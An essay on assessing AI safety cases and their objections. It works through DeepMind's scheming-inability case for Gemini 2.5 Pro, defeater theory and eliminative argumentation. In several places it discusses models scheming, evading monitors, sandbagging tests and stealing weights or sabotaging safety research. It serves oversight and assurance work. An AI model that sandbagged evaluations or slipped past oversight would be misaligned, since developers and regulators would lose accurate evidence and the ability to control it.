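# Judging whether an AI safety case has answered its objections

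## What a safety case is and where objections enter it

A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Companies that run nuclear plants, railways and offshore oil platforms in Britain have written safety cases for decades, usually because the law required one before they could operate. Since 2024, developers of the most capable AI systems have begun to write them too. An objection is any stated reason to doubt some part of such an argument. Many safety cases list objections with a reply to each, but a case can reply to every objection on a long list and still be inadequate.

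A safety case is an argument that a system's remaining risk is acceptable. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, distinguish it from a checklist of good practices, which records what the developer did, and from a file of test results. The burden of proof is on the developer, so the system counts as unsafe until a convincing argument shows otherwise. Typically the developer writes the case, a reviewer inside or outside the company examines it, and a board or regulator then uses it to make a decision, such as whether to release the system.

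### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a precise statement about the system or its surroundings. Evidence is the result of a test, an analysis or a review. The argument is the reasoning that connects the two. British nuclear inspectors work from the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), which expects a clear trail from claims through arguments to evidence. At the head of the trail stands the top-level claim, the conclusion of the whole case. Below it the writer splits the claim into smaller ones until each is narrow enough for evidence to bear on it. Simplified from a sketch by Buhl and colleagues, a case for an AI model might run like this:

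```
TOP-LEVEL CLAIM
The model poses no unacceptable risk in this deployment.
 |
 ARGUMENT
 A model that crosses none of the capability "red lines"
 cannot cause a catastrophe, even if it tries.
 |
 +-- SUBCLAIM: The red lines cover every ability
 |   that a catastrophe would require.
 |     EVIDENCE: risk identification report, expert consultation
 |
 +-- SUBCLAIM: The model crosses none of the red lines.
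       EVIDENCE: test results, report from outside attackers
```

The sketch defines an unacceptable risk as a chance of at least one in ten million per year of an event that kills a thousand or more people. No test of a model measures a probability that small, so the argument has to infer from "the model failed these tests" that the risk is below that threshold. Most of the difficulty is in justifying that inference.

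Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell*, require that the subclaims together entail the claim above them. If the subclaims only make that claim likely, the writer must flag the gap and treat it with special care. They also separate what a piece of evidence is from what it means. For example, "the model solved none of the hacking tasks" reports a measurement, but concluding from it that the model cannot hack into a protected network is an interpretation that needs its own justification.

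Objections can enter at any of these points. A critic of the sketch might dispute a claim by arguing that the model does cross a red line. They might dispute the inference by arguing that several abilities, each below its red line, could add up to a catastrophe, or the evidence by arguing that the model may have done worse on the tests than it could have. Bloomfield and Rushby call such challenges defeaters and treat them as part of the argument itself. Each defeater gets its own small case, with argument and evidence, to refute or support it. The only unrefuted defeaters a finished safety case may contain are those its owners have identified as residual risks.

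### From nuclear plants to AI developers

Safety cases spread through British industry after accidents. *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016) traces the nuclear requirement to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, which led to the Nuclear Installations Act of 1959 and its revision in 1965. The 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform led to safety cases in the offshore industry. Regulations introduced them on the railways in 1994, after the Clapham accident of 1988 and while privatisation was dividing the network among many companies. The Ministry of Defence made them an essential part of its purchasing in 1996.

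Aviation, which writers on AI often cite, is a mixed example. Air traffic services and British military aircraft use safety cases, but civil aircraft certification does not require them, and civil aircraft have extremely low accident rates.

The change reflected a different idea of regulation. Under older rules, an operator had to meet specified design standards. Now the regulator sets a goal, and the operator has to show that it has met that goal. In Britain the goal is usually to reduce risk until any further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth.

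It is hard to say how well safety cases work. Sujan and colleagues found that industries had adopted them because writing safety reasoning down seems plainly better than leaving it implicit, but found no empirical evidence that regulation with safety cases works better than regulation without them. A review of the British rules for major chemical hazards, which require safety cases, found no direct evidence that the rules had lowered accident risks. The inquiry into the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft seriously criticised how its safety case had been put together and assessed. Buhl and colleagues note that practitioners mostly think the method is effective, but this is the opinion of people who use it.

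AI developers and governments had their own reasons to take up safety cases. The leading companies already had safety frameworks, which are company-wide policies that name dangerous capabilities and set thresholds for them. A framework can allow the release of a model below the threshold, but a safety case must also justify the threshold by explaining why a model below it is safe enough. Buhl and colleagues also valued the flexibility of safety cases. They argued that the technology changes too fast for detailed rules, so a regulator could state the required outcome and leave the method to the developer, who knows the system best. They acknowledged that nobody yet knew how to assure the safety of much more dangerous systems, and that regulators would need to build the capacity to review the cases.

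AI developers and government researchers took up safety cases quickly. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute made safety cases a research programme in 2024, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind wrote them into their safety frameworks. The International AI Safety Report, an expert survey of the field, takes its definition of a safety case from two 2024 papers, one by Buhl and colleagues and the other by Joshua Clymer and colleagues.

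### Google DeepMind's scheming case

*Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (Mary Phuong and colleagues, 2025) contains Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a large language model. This is one of the few public safety cases with an explicit structure. It concerns scheming, meaning that a model covertly pursues aims its developer did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) sets out the case's structure. The top-level claim is that the model, in a given deployment inside the company, "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". DeepMind can therefore support the claim without proving that Gemini's aims are good.

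Two branches support the claim. According to one, a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it had both top human-level stealth and at least basic situational awareness. Stealth here means acting against the developer's wishes without the overseers noticing. Situational awareness means knowing facts about oneself and one's deployment, using them to get things done, and seeking out more of them. The other branch says that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of the two. With H for severe harm through scheming, S for stealth and A for situational awareness, the argument is:

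H → (S and A)
not S, or not A
therefore, not H

If both premises hold, the conclusion follows, and it is enough to show that Gemini lacks one of the two abilities. This relies on the first premise, that severe harm requires both. If severe harm required situational awareness but no great stealth, evidence that Gemini is bad at stealth would not support the conclusion, and the whole case would depend on the tests of situational awareness.

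The authors argue that a model would need stealth by analogy with human employees. Ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging the company, so a model under similar oversight would need to be as stealthy as those people. They cite expert consensus for the need for situational awareness. The second branch rests on tests. Five tasks test stealth, for example by asking the model to cover its tracks or to word forbidden content so that an automated monitor misses it, and the authors compare the model's results with those of human participants. Eleven tasks test situational awareness. In most of them, the model must realise that it has to change a configuration file to finish its job. The case covers immediate successors of the tested models for four months, so it makes no claim about Google's current models.

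Phuong and colleagues published objections to their own argument. Barrett and colleagues credit them with nine distinct ones:

| Objection the DeepMind authors listed | What it puts in doubt |
|---|---|
| The model may have some other superhuman skill, such as coding beyond human comprehension, that lets it do harm without triggering oversight | That harm requires top human-level stealth |
| The model may act too fast for human overseers | The same |
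| AI agents may have more chances to do harm than a person has, and so need less stealth | The same |
| Oversight of AI may be weaker than oversight of staff, especially when people must review large volumes of AI-written code | That AI faces oversight as strong as employees do |
| Economic pressure may lead the developer to settle for weaker oversight | The same |
| The stealth tests may be too hard or too specific to predict sabotage of code or research | That the tests reflect real stealth |
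| The situational-awareness tests may be too hard or too specific | That the tests reflect real awareness |
| Low scores may understate the model's ability, because it underperformed on purpose, recognised the test, or lacked better supporting software | Both sets of test results |
| The human comparison scores are few and noisy | That the model is worse than people at stealth |

This list is unusually candid, and the reviewers said the same of the whole case. But the list's coverage is uneven. Five of the nine objections are to the comparison between AI systems and human employees, and the other four are to the tests. None is to the claim that severe harm requires situational awareness. The authors called their objections important but held that the case would still stand in the near future.

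### Why Anthropic writes risk reports

Anthropic calls its own documents "risk reports" rather than safety cases. Bowman (2025) explained why in a talk, *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, which presented the company's pilot report on sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4. In many fields, Bowman said, "safety case" implies rigorous methods based on decades of experience and failure statistics, and AI safety has nothing comparable yet. A traditional safety case has a higher standard of proof, since it is meant to demonstrate that a system is acceptably safe. The risk report explains, over some 60 pages, why its writers think the risk of a catastrophe through sabotage is very low.

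The company had hoped to make a more traditional case built on three largely independent arguments: the model could not commit catastrophic sabotage, it did not intend to, and staff would notice and stop it if it tried. None of these was strong enough. Without monitoring, current models can already do "a lot of quite scary things", in Bowman's words. The argument from intentions almost worked, but the team could not rule out rare episodes in which something in the context makes a model depart from its normal behaviour. No leading developer had all the monitoring infrastructure required for the third argument. So the team listed nine pathways to catastrophe, such as a model stealing its own weights or tampering with safety research, and used a few dozen smaller claims to argue that the risk along each was low.

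Bowman's remark about scary things is relevant to the DeepMind case, which is an inability argument of the kind Anthropic found dubious. The remark does not refute the case, because Bowman was describing models that nobody watches, whereas the DeepMind case assumes that overseers watch Gemini about as closely as they watch staff. But it shows how much the claim of inability depends on that assumption, which is the main target of the case's own list of objections.

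A risk report is also open to objections. Its conclusion that "the risk is very low" rests on claims and evidence, and a tenth pathway that the report missed would damage that conclusion just as a false premise damages a safety case.

### What safety engineers find missing

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, think that AI developers have adopted the name of the safety case but left out much of the method. They mainly object to when developers make the case. In older industries, work on a safety case begins with the design and continues until the system goes out of service. Engineers make an aircraft engine safe through careful decisions throughout its development, and firing birds into it is one check among many. AI developers currently make their case mostly at the point of release, as in the DeepMind case, by arguing that they tested the finished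 model and found nothing bad enough to withhold it.

AI safety cases lack the risk assessment that should come first. A safety engineer starts by identifying hazards, meaning potential sources of harm, then removes them or makes them less likely or less severe, and records each in a log. A named owner then decides whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more to reduce it. AI cases tend to start instead from a few catastrophic scenarios, and the threshold for catastrophe differs from paper to paper. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a badly specified goal becomes a hazard only once it could cause billions of dollars in damage, and who decides.

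A safety case can also fail to explain how its evidence supports a claim. One published template attaches evidence directly to the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, with no argument for why that evidence is enough. This is a serious defect for anyone looking for objections, because a reviewer cannot easily challenge an inference that nobody has written down.

Feakins and colleagues conclude that AI developers cannot appeal to the record of other industries unless they adopt those industries' methods. That is fair, though the findings of Sujan and colleagues suggest that this record was never as strong as either side implies. Feakins and colleagues also concede that many of the older quantitative methods may work poorly for AI. Hazard analysis is worth doing regardless of the record, because without a systematic account of what could go wrong, nobody can tell which objections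 are missing from a list. Bowman reports that at Anthropic, working through the pathways exposed a problem with file permissions that no one had been tracking and that mattered to two or three of them.

A filled-in list of objections and replies therefore leaves three questions open. The first is whether each reply is good. Saying that the DeepMind case will hold for the near future does not make the human comparison scores less noisy, though testing more people might. The second is whether the list includes the right objections. The list in the DeepMind case had no row for the premise that harm requires situational awareness. The third is whether the remaining doubts permit the decision. Even if every entry is accurate and nothing is missing, someone still has to judge whether to deploy the model inside the company despite those doubts.

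## Kinds of objection to a safety argument

Whether a reply works depends on what the objection attacks. A critic may argue that a claim is false, or accept that it could be true but argue that the evidence does not show it. A reply that answers the first objection may not address the second at all. The philosopher John Pollock drew this distinction while studying how people reason from evidence that falls short of proof, and safety engineers have since borrowed his terms.

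### Rebutting and undercutting defeaters

Someone who has seen many swans, all of them white, has a reason to think that all swans are white. If they then see a black swan in Australia, they must give up that conclusion, even though every swan they saw earlier was white. By contrast, anyone who rejects the conclusion of a valid deduction must also reject a premise. Pollock, in *Defeasible Reasoning*, calls reasoning defeasible when new information, known as a defeater, can overturn its conclusion without refuting its premises. An argument from test results to safety is usually defeasible, since it can fail even if every recorded result is accurate.

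Pollock (1994), in *Justification and Defeat*, distinguishes two kinds of defeater. Where P is a reason for believing Q:

```
Rebutting defeater:     a reason to believe that Q is false
Undercutting defeater:  a reason to doubt that P would be true
                        only if Q were true
```

Suppose an object looks red, which is a reason to think it is red. The observer then learns that red lights are shining on it, and that red lights can make things look red when they are not. This information is an undercutting defeater. It means the observer should stop inferring the object's colour from its appearance, but it is not evidence that the object isn't red, since red objects look red in red light too.

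A rebutting defeater is an opposing reason that has to be weighed against the original one. If one reliable friend reports rain and an equally reliable friend reports sunshine, Pollock thinks the listener should believe neither, but better evidence on one side could settle the matter. An undercutting defeater makes the original reason stop counting. For example, an object's red appearance is no longer a reason to think it is red once we learn that red lights are shining on it. Looking ten more times under the same lights wouldn't help, but carrying the object to a window would.

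The word "rebuttal" can be confusing because Stephen Toulmin had already used it differently in *The Uses of Argument* (1958). Toulmin built on the work of the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* recounts, and distinguished an argument's warrant from its rebuttals. The warrant is the general rule that justifies the step from the facts to the claim. A rebuttal is an exception to that rule, introduced by "unless", as in "the object looks red, so it is red, unless red light is shining on it". Pollock calls such an exception an undercutting defeater. A reviewer who finds "rebuttal" in a list of replies should check which meaning the writer intended.

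### Objections to a premise or to evidence

A critic can raise either of Pollock's kinds of objection without disputing a premise, but can also dispute a premise directly. In *Epistemic Cognition*, a chapter of the manual for the reasoning program OSCAR, Pollock allows rebutting defeaters against premises but holds that "no sense can be made of undercutting defeat for premises". An undercutting defeater attacks an inference, and a bare premise is not inferred from anything.

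Most premises in a safety case rest on further claims or evidence, so Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, let an objection, or defeater, apply to any part of a case, including another defeater. In their example, an electrician fits a new light and argues that it is in order because the bulb, the switch and the wiring are in order. Someone objects that the light works now but may fail soon. This objection undermines the inference from the three premises to the conclusion, even if all three are true.

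An objection can rebut a premise but only weaken the conclusion that rests on it. The DeepMind case assumes that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. Barrett and colleagues give the CrowdStrike outage of 2024 as a counterexample, when a faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows systems and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. They also cite Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost more than $460 million in 2012 after a faulty software deployment, but that loss is below their own $1 billion threshold for severe harm, so CrowdStrike is the stronger example. The outage rebuts the premise about people, which removes a reason for thinking that Gemini could not cause severe harm, but it is not evidence that Gemini could.

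In their method, Bloomfield and colleagues mark a claim as unsupported when an ordinary defeater against it is sustained. They mark it as false only if the defeater states the claim's exact negation.

### What each kind requires of a reply

In one step of the DeepMind case, the evidence is that Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse than people on the stealth tasks, and the conclusion is that it lacks top human-level stealth. Critics can attack the evidence, the conclusion or the inference between them, and each kind of objection needs a different reply.

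| What the objection attacks | Objection | What a reply has to show |
|---|---|---|
| The conclusion (rebutting) | In one of the stealth tasks, models swayed people's decisions 35 to 56% of the time without detection | That this falls short of top human-level stealth, or reflects some other skill |
| The inference (undercutting) | The model may have underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging | That a model with the ability would probably not have scored so low |
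| The evidence (a premise) | The human comparison scores are few and noisy | That the model still does worse when more people take the tests |

The rebutting objection is the weakest of the three. Barrett and colleagues count the result as slight evidence against DeepMind's conclusion, but they also think the task measures persuasion more than stealth. That point undercuts the objection, so DeepMind could use it in a reply.

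Sandbagging is harder to answer, and a measure that Bloomfield and colleagues recommend for weighing evidence helps to explain why. For a claim C and evidence E, it compares how probable the evidence would be if the claim were true with how probable it would be if the claim were false:

log [ P(E | C) / P(E | not C) ]

Let C be the claim that the model lacks the ability, and E a low score. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model without the ability scores low 95% of the time, and that a capable model doing its best scores low 5% of the time. The ratio inside the brackets is then 19, so a low score is strong evidence for the claim. Now let s be the probability that a capable model would hide its ability on every test, and so score low as often as an incapable one. If the scores are otherwise independent, the ratio after n low scores is

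1 / [ s + (1 − s)(1/19)ⁿ ]

If the probability s that a capable model would hide its ability is one half, a single low score gives a likelihood ratio of 1.9, and further low scores cannot raise it above 2. If a capable model would certainly hide its ability, the ratio is exactly 1 and the tests provide no evidence. More testing of the same kind could resolve an objection about noisy results, but it cannot answer the objection that the test would have given the same result if the claim were false.

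The developer might have separate evidence for the claim, for example from studying the model's internal workings. Pollock holds that a conclusion stands if at least one undefeated argument supports it, so the claim could survive on that evidence. The objection to the tests would still stand, so the developer should stop citing the low scores as support. To answer the objection directly, the developer has to address the tests. Barrett and colleagues found no argument in the DeepMind case for ruling out sandbagging, no technique to counter it, and no analysis of how much it would change the conclusion.

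### Hazards, limitations and residual doubts

A hazard is a danger in the world, whereas an objection challenges an argument. Bloomfield and colleagues write that "a defeater for an argument is like a hazard to a system", and add that some defeaters reveal hazards nobody had considered. Hazards and objections are hard to separate when a hazard is at the edge of what a claim covers. Barrett and colleagues imagine an engineer who gives a coding agent access to live systems. The agent proposes a risky change to the settings, a reviewer approves it, and Google Cloud fails for airlines and hospitals. The agent needs neither stealth nor situational awareness to cause this harm. The scenario is an objection to DeepMind's top-level claim because that claim covers severe harm of any kind. If DeepMind narrowed the claim to harm through scheming, which is one of the remedies the reviewers suggest, the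 objection would no longer apply, but the hazard would be just as dangerous and another safety argument would have to address it.

A stated limitation marks where a result stops applying, and it doesn't weaken an argument that stays within that limit. DeepMind's four-month limit, for example, becomes an objection only when someone relies on the case for a later model. Sandbagging is a harder example, because DeepMind acknowledges it as a limitation of its tests and then relies on the low scores anyway. Barrett and colleagues therefore call it an undercutting defeater that DeepMind identified itself. The weakness affects the argument in the same way whether it is listed as a limitation or a defeater.

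An objection becomes a residual doubt when someone has assessed the risk it poses and accepted that risk for stated reasons. Bloomfield and colleagues call this a residual risk and require a justification that covers its likelihood and impact. The DeepMind researchers seem to have accepted the risk from economic pressure, since they expected their case to hold despite that objection. But they did not estimate the risk or explain why it was tolerable, as Barrett and colleagues point out, so the objection is still open.

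### Countercases

A countercase is a full argument, with its own evidence, that the top-level claim or one of its main supports is false or unproven. In a set of argument templates for autonomous systems, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) suggest writing one to find doubts. Barrett and colleagues wrote three against the DeepMind case, arguing only that it had not justified its conclusion, not that severe harm would occur.

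Showing that a safety argument fails is easier than showing that the system is unsafe. If a case infers safety from three supports together, refuting any one of them breaks the argument but does not show that the system is unsafe. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that concluding otherwise would be the fallacy of denying the antecedent, because "if A then B" and "not A" together imply nothing about B. A critic who wants to show that the system is dangerous needs further evidence.

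Countercases can expose replies that depend on one another. Suppose a critic objects that the stealth tests are weak, and the developer replies that human overseers would catch any sabotage. Another critic objects that the overseers have too much code to read, and the developer replies that the tests show the model could not exploit this. Each objection looks answered when read separately, but a countercase that assumes both weaknesses at once would show that neither safeguard has independent support.

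Countercases can also reveal that part of an argument is missing. Reviewers who work through a case part by part tend to object to what is there, so they may overlook an omission, such as the lack of any claim about how the company controls changes to a model after testing. Writing a countercase involves asking what a sufficient argument would have needed. One of the three countercases against DeepMind concerned such a gap, because DeepMind's case relied on tests of the model and left out how the company manages changes and makes safety decisions. A countercase can also be wrong, so its claims and evidence need checking too.

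### A taxonomy of defeaters from published cases

Reviewers often look for objections unsystematically and tend to find the ones their own experience suggests. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, tried to give them a checklist. They searched three databases for papers published from 2004 to 2024, using terms such as "safety cases", "defeaters", "fallacies" and "doubts", and followed citations to and from the key papers. The team excluded the many papers that contained part of a safety case but no defeaters, and added its own safety arguments for small drones. This produced six safety arguments from ten papers. Two team members independently coded each distinct defeater, then merged overlapping codes and settled on seven categories.

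For each category, the table gives a drone example and a comparable objection to the DeepMind case. Most of the DeepMind objections come from the review by Barrett and colleagues.

| Category | Drone example | Comparable objection to the DeepMind case |
|---|---|---|
| Logical fallacies | A fixed-wing drone completed the mission, so a four-rotor drone will too | AI systems may differ from employees in ways that matter for oversight |
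| Contextual | Strong wind drains the battery faster than expected | Leaked credentials supply access that the model could not have gained alone |
| Evidence validity | The tests of maximum wind speed left out turbulent wind | The stealth tasks may not predict sabotage of code or research |
| Requirements | The interference detector is not sensitive enough | The case does not define "severe harm" |
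| Structural | The transmitter fails and has no backup | Several layers of oversight may fail for the same reason |
| Adversarial | An attacker jams the drone's communications | The model underperforms on purpose |
| Uncertainty | Random turbulence defeats obstacle avoidance | Experts have not agreed how much situational awareness severe harm requires |

Most of the categories carry over easily to AI. The adversarial one fits worst, because its drone example involves an outside attacker, whereas a sandbagging system produces misleading evidence about itself when tested. The machine learning entries cover problems such as incomplete training data and changing conditions, but not a model that hides an ability. Six safety arguments are also a small basis for a general list, especially when some come from the team itself. Gohar and colleagues acknowledge the small sample and the overlaps between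 categories, and warn that a fixed list may discourage people from looking for new kinds of defeater. They have applied the taxonomy to one new drone case but have not yet tested it with users.

Categories can help a reviewer find objections, but an objection's category does not determine what the reply must show. Gohar and colleagues' contextual category includes both a battery that comes loose in flight and a misconfigured monitor that gives false battery readings. The loose battery is a reason to think the drone will lose power, while the faulty monitor is only a reason to distrust the readings, since the battery may be full.

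*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) sorts defeaters by the part of the case they attack. Its safety case for a company named RobotCorp reuses DeepMind's inability argument and adds controls on the model. One defeater is that an AI system may use strategies with no human counterpart, so comparing it with people understates the risk. This defeater remains unresolved against the inability argument, where it would be a structural flaw, but it matters less to the whole case, which relies mainly on the controls. A developer who reuses replies from an earlier case has to assess each objection again, because one that was minor when the case relied on controls could defeat a case that relies on inability.

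## What it takes to answer an objection

In Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method for building and examining safety cases, a developer can settle an objection in three ways. They can refute it by showing, with argument and evidence, that it does not hold. They can sustain it by showing that it does hold, and then repair the system, the claim or the argument. Or they can accept it as a residual doubt and give their reasons. A written response answers an objection only if it does one of these things.

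An objection may start as no more than "I think there is something wrong here". In the process that Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) describe in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, someone then investigates and either dismisses the worry or sharpens it into a specific challenge, which gets its own small case, or subcase. Until the investigation is finished, the challenged claim counts as "unsupported", even if the objector has proved nothing. So does every claim that depends on it, up to the top-level claim.

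| State of the objection | Effect on the claim it challenges | What the developer does next |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has finished investigating it | The claim is unsupported | Finish the investigation |
| Sustained | The claim is unsupported | Repair the system, the claim or the argument |
| Refuted | The claim stands as if nobody had objected | Keep the record for later reviewers |
| Accepted as a residual doubt | The claim stands as if nobody had objected | Justify the acceptance |

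### Refuting an objection

A reply can be correct and still fail to refute the objection. Bloomfield and colleagues give the example of the electrician's new light and the objection that it works now but may soon fail. The objection is true if the bulb, the switch or the wiring is about to fail, so a refutation has to rule out all three. Evidence that the bulb is a long-life LED addresses only the bulb. Nobody has looked into the switch or the wiring, so the objection is still open and the claim that the light is in order is still unsupported.

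Under the rules that Bloomfield and colleagues set out, a reply to an objection restores the challenged claim only if it shows that the objection is false, either with evidence that contradicts it or with a sound argument for its exact negation. A reply that only weakens the objection leaves it unsupported, and an unsupported objection still blocks the claim. Elsewhere in the same report, they apply a looser rule, calling an objection refuted once there is a good argument against any part of its support. The stricter rule fits better with putting the burden of proof on the developer.

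One objection to the DeepMind case is that its human comparison scores are few and noisy. DeepMind could correctly reply that noise is as likely to have hidden part of the human lead as to have exaggerated it. This reply makes the objection less worrying, but it doesn't show that Gemini is worse than people at stealth.

### Sustaining an objection and repairing the case

If the objection is right, the case is unsound and the system may also be flawed. In the light example, Bloomfield and colleagues replace the claim with one that the light works now and should keep working for a specified time under a specified pattern of use, and they argue for the present and the future separately. They add that in practice an engineer would concede the objection at once and revise the case, without first building an elaborate subcase for it. If the system is flawed, one possible repair is a monitor that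 detects the dangerous condition during operation and prevents it from causing harm.

A repair is finished only when the developer can refute the original objection against the revised case. Bloomfield and Rushby describe two ways to record this. The developer can mark the objection as "addressed" and keep it as a comment, with a note on the original problem and its solution. Or they can rewrite the subcase that sustained the objection so that the subcase refutes it. Rewriting takes more work but gives a reviewer more to check, because a person applies the "addressed" label by hand.

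Developers with many open objections have to choose where to start. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies Assurance 2.0 to an argument that an AI system cannot give attackers significant help with cyberattacks. The paper suggests ranking objections by how much each could reduce confidence in the top-level claim, whether it threatens the logic of the argument, how likely it is to be sustained, and how much effort it would take to resolve. This is a sensible way to schedule the work, but a low-ranked objection stays open until someone answers it.

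### Accepting an objection as a residual doubt

When Bloomfield and colleagues check whether an argument holds together, they treat an accepted objection as false, as if it had been refuted. A developer could therefore make any safety case pass the check by relabelling its open objections as accepted residual doubts.

The required justification prevents this. Bloomfield and Rushby allow a developer to set a doubt aside only if the likelihood that doing so is a mistake, combined with the worst consequences, falls below a threshold of concern. The developer must eliminate or reduce any single doubt that exceeds the threshold. Many small doubts can also exceed it together.

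In one of their examples, engineers designed a system to survive the failure of one sensor. Two sensors could fail at once, but historical records suggest that tolerating one failure is sufficient. An AI developer who wants to accept the risk of sandbagging has much less evidence to rely on because, as Bowman pointed out, AI safety has no comparable failure statistics. The developer can still accept the doubt, but the justification will rest mostly on judgement, and the developer should say so.

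In their review of the DeepMind case, Barrett and colleagues add that someone must have communicated the risk assessment, as well as made it, and someone must have accepted the risk. They suggest that reviewers estimate the residual risk themselves before reading the developer's estimate, to avoid being biased by it.

### Why "noted" and "future work" are not answers

A reply of "Noted" shows that someone read the objection. It gives no reason to think the objection is false, changes nothing in the system or the case, and doesn't assess the risk. The objection still has no subcase answering it, so the claim it challenges is still unsupported.

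"Future work" can be more informative because it may describe how the developer hopes to refute the objection or fix the problem. But the claim stays unsupported until the developer does so. Bloomfield and colleagues call a case "open" while it contains unsupported claims or objections that nobody has refuted or accepted. A company that relies on an open case to deploy a system is acting before the safety argument is complete.

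The table shows five invented replies to the objection about noisy human scores.

| Reply | What it achieves |
|---|---|
| "We tested 200 more people, and the model still scored well below them." | Refutes the objection, if the new study is sound |
| "With more people tested, the gap disappeared. We have dropped this claim and now rely on monitoring." | Sustains the objection and repairs the argument, if the monitoring is good enough |
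| "The comparison is still noisy. Our assessment of the risk over the next four months is attached, and the head of safety has accepted it." | Accepts a residual doubt, if the assessment justifies it |
| "We acknowledge this limitation." | Nothing |
| "We plan a larger study." | Nothing yet |

A plan for later work can be part of a proper acceptance, but the developer would have to assess the risk of running the system until the work is done, explain why that risk is tolerable, and state what would reopen the decision. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard record with space for all of this. Each card gives an objection a status, such as open, mitigated or residual. It also has fields for the reasons behind any dismissal, the limits of any fix, the risk that remains and the events that should trigger reassessment.

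One of their sample cards concerns a drone that combines data from several sensors to detect other aircraft. When the sensors disagree, the drone can switch back and forth between "avoid" and "ignore", and in two of eight test flights it took evasive action late. The card describes a fix, which keeps the optical sensor from pointing too close to the sun, and cites 50 repeated flights as evidence for it. Despite this evidence, the card still lists the objection as "open", because some airframes cannot use the fix and the drone might still miss an approaching aircraft.

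A vague doubt is a reasonable place to start, but someone has to make it specific before anyone can answer it. Gohar and colleagues found several published objections that amounted to "Unless it doesn't work". Nobody can refute these objections or repair the safety case in response, because they don't identify a way of failing.

### Eliminative argumentation

Assurance 2.0 starts with an argument that the system is safe and uses objections to test it, whereas eliminative argumentation starts with the objections. The idea goes back to Francis Bacon, who proposed in 1620 that investigators could establish a scientific theory by refuting the reasons it might be false. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, in *Eliminative Induction*, apply it to safety cases and other arguments about engineered systems. In their view, a claim is justified only to the extent that someone has eliminated reasons for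 doubting it, so a successful test adds confidence only when an engineer can name the doubt it removes.

Their example is a medical device with a keypad, and the claim is that the markings on the keys are unambiguous. Two discoveries would contradict the claim: an expert review might find an ambiguity, or the logs might show that users had misread a key. The review found no ambiguity and the logs show no such errors. A conventional safety case would probably stop there. Goodenough and colleagues go on to ask what could be wrong with the evidence, and the two original doubts become six more specific ones:

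| Doubt | State |
|---|---|
| The experts reviewed an old version of the design | Eliminated |
| The review process was deficient | Eliminated, since it followed accepted practice |
| The logs are inaccurate | Eliminated |
| There were too few trials to expose every ambiguity | Eliminated |
| The users in the trials were not typical | Remaining |
| The conditions of use were not typical | Remaining |

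They write the result as 4|6, read as "four out of six", meaning that the team has identified six doubts and eliminated four. It is not a fraction or a probability. The two original doubts are not counted because the specific ones have replaced them.

The score can rise without any progress on the doubts that remain. If the team thinks of 20 trivial doubts about the keypad and eliminates them all, the score rises to 24|26, but the two remaining doubts are just as serious as before. Goodenough and colleagues find the total uninteresting and focus on the remaining doubts, which the team can investigate or leave. The score also leaves out any doubt that nobody thought of. Goodenough and colleagues accept that people can always raise more doubts, and they stop when no further doubt seems credible. *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument* (Goodenough, 2015) nevertheless describes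 an eliminative argument as one that identifies all sources of doubt, though no team can know that it has found them all.

### Whether to keep a positive argument

Bloomfield and colleagues support eliminative arguments in their software and acknowledge that engineers have used them successfully on real systems, including the one that protects the Large Hadron Collider. But they prefer a finished safety case to argue positively that the system is safe. One reason is that the developer should have refuted or accepted every objection by then, leaving the argument that survived. They quote a colleague, Shankar, who says that "an assurance argument is a brief, not a debate". Some people also think reviewers should judge the finished argument without following the developers' earlier disputes, so the software can hide refuted objections or show them.

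Bloomfield and Rushby also want a safety case to show near-complete understanding of how the system works, what its hazards are and how the design deals with them. An engineer could eliminate a long list of doubts without showing that understanding.

The choice has less to do with logic than it may seem. An eliminative argument has this form, where D1 to Dn are the possible reasons why the system is unsafe:

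```
If the system is unsafe, then D1 or D2 or ... or Dn is true.
None of D1 to Dn is true.
Therefore the system is not unsafe.
```

The first line holds only if the list covers every way the system could be unsafe. It is equivalent to "if none of D1 to Dn is true, the system is safe", and a positive argument that works through a list of hazards relies on the same premise, so neither form of argument can make up for an incomplete list. Bloomfield and Rushby require the writer to state, as a separate claim, that the list of hazards is complete, so that reviewers can challenge that claim directly. Goodenough and colleagues do much the same by attaching to the inference itself the doubt that the team may not have identified all the relevant errors.

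Supporters of eliminative argumentation mostly defend it on psychological grounds. People who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to notice the evidence that agrees with them. BlackBerry QNX, which makes operating systems for cars and other safety-critical products, therefore asks its engineers to record every doubt they have about safety. According to its paper *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation*, this makes confirmation bias useful, because the engineers look for evidence that the system is unsafe. This is a company's account of its own practice, but the reasoning is plausible. Bloomfield and colleagues accept much of it, and they too want developers to raise doubts deliberately to guard against bias.

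The two approaches can work together. During development, engineers can try to show that the system is unsafe. They can then present a positive argument for its safety, along with the record of what they tried. A reviewer should ask for that record even if the software can hide it, because an argument written by one side contains only the objections that side chose to mention.

### What practitioners report

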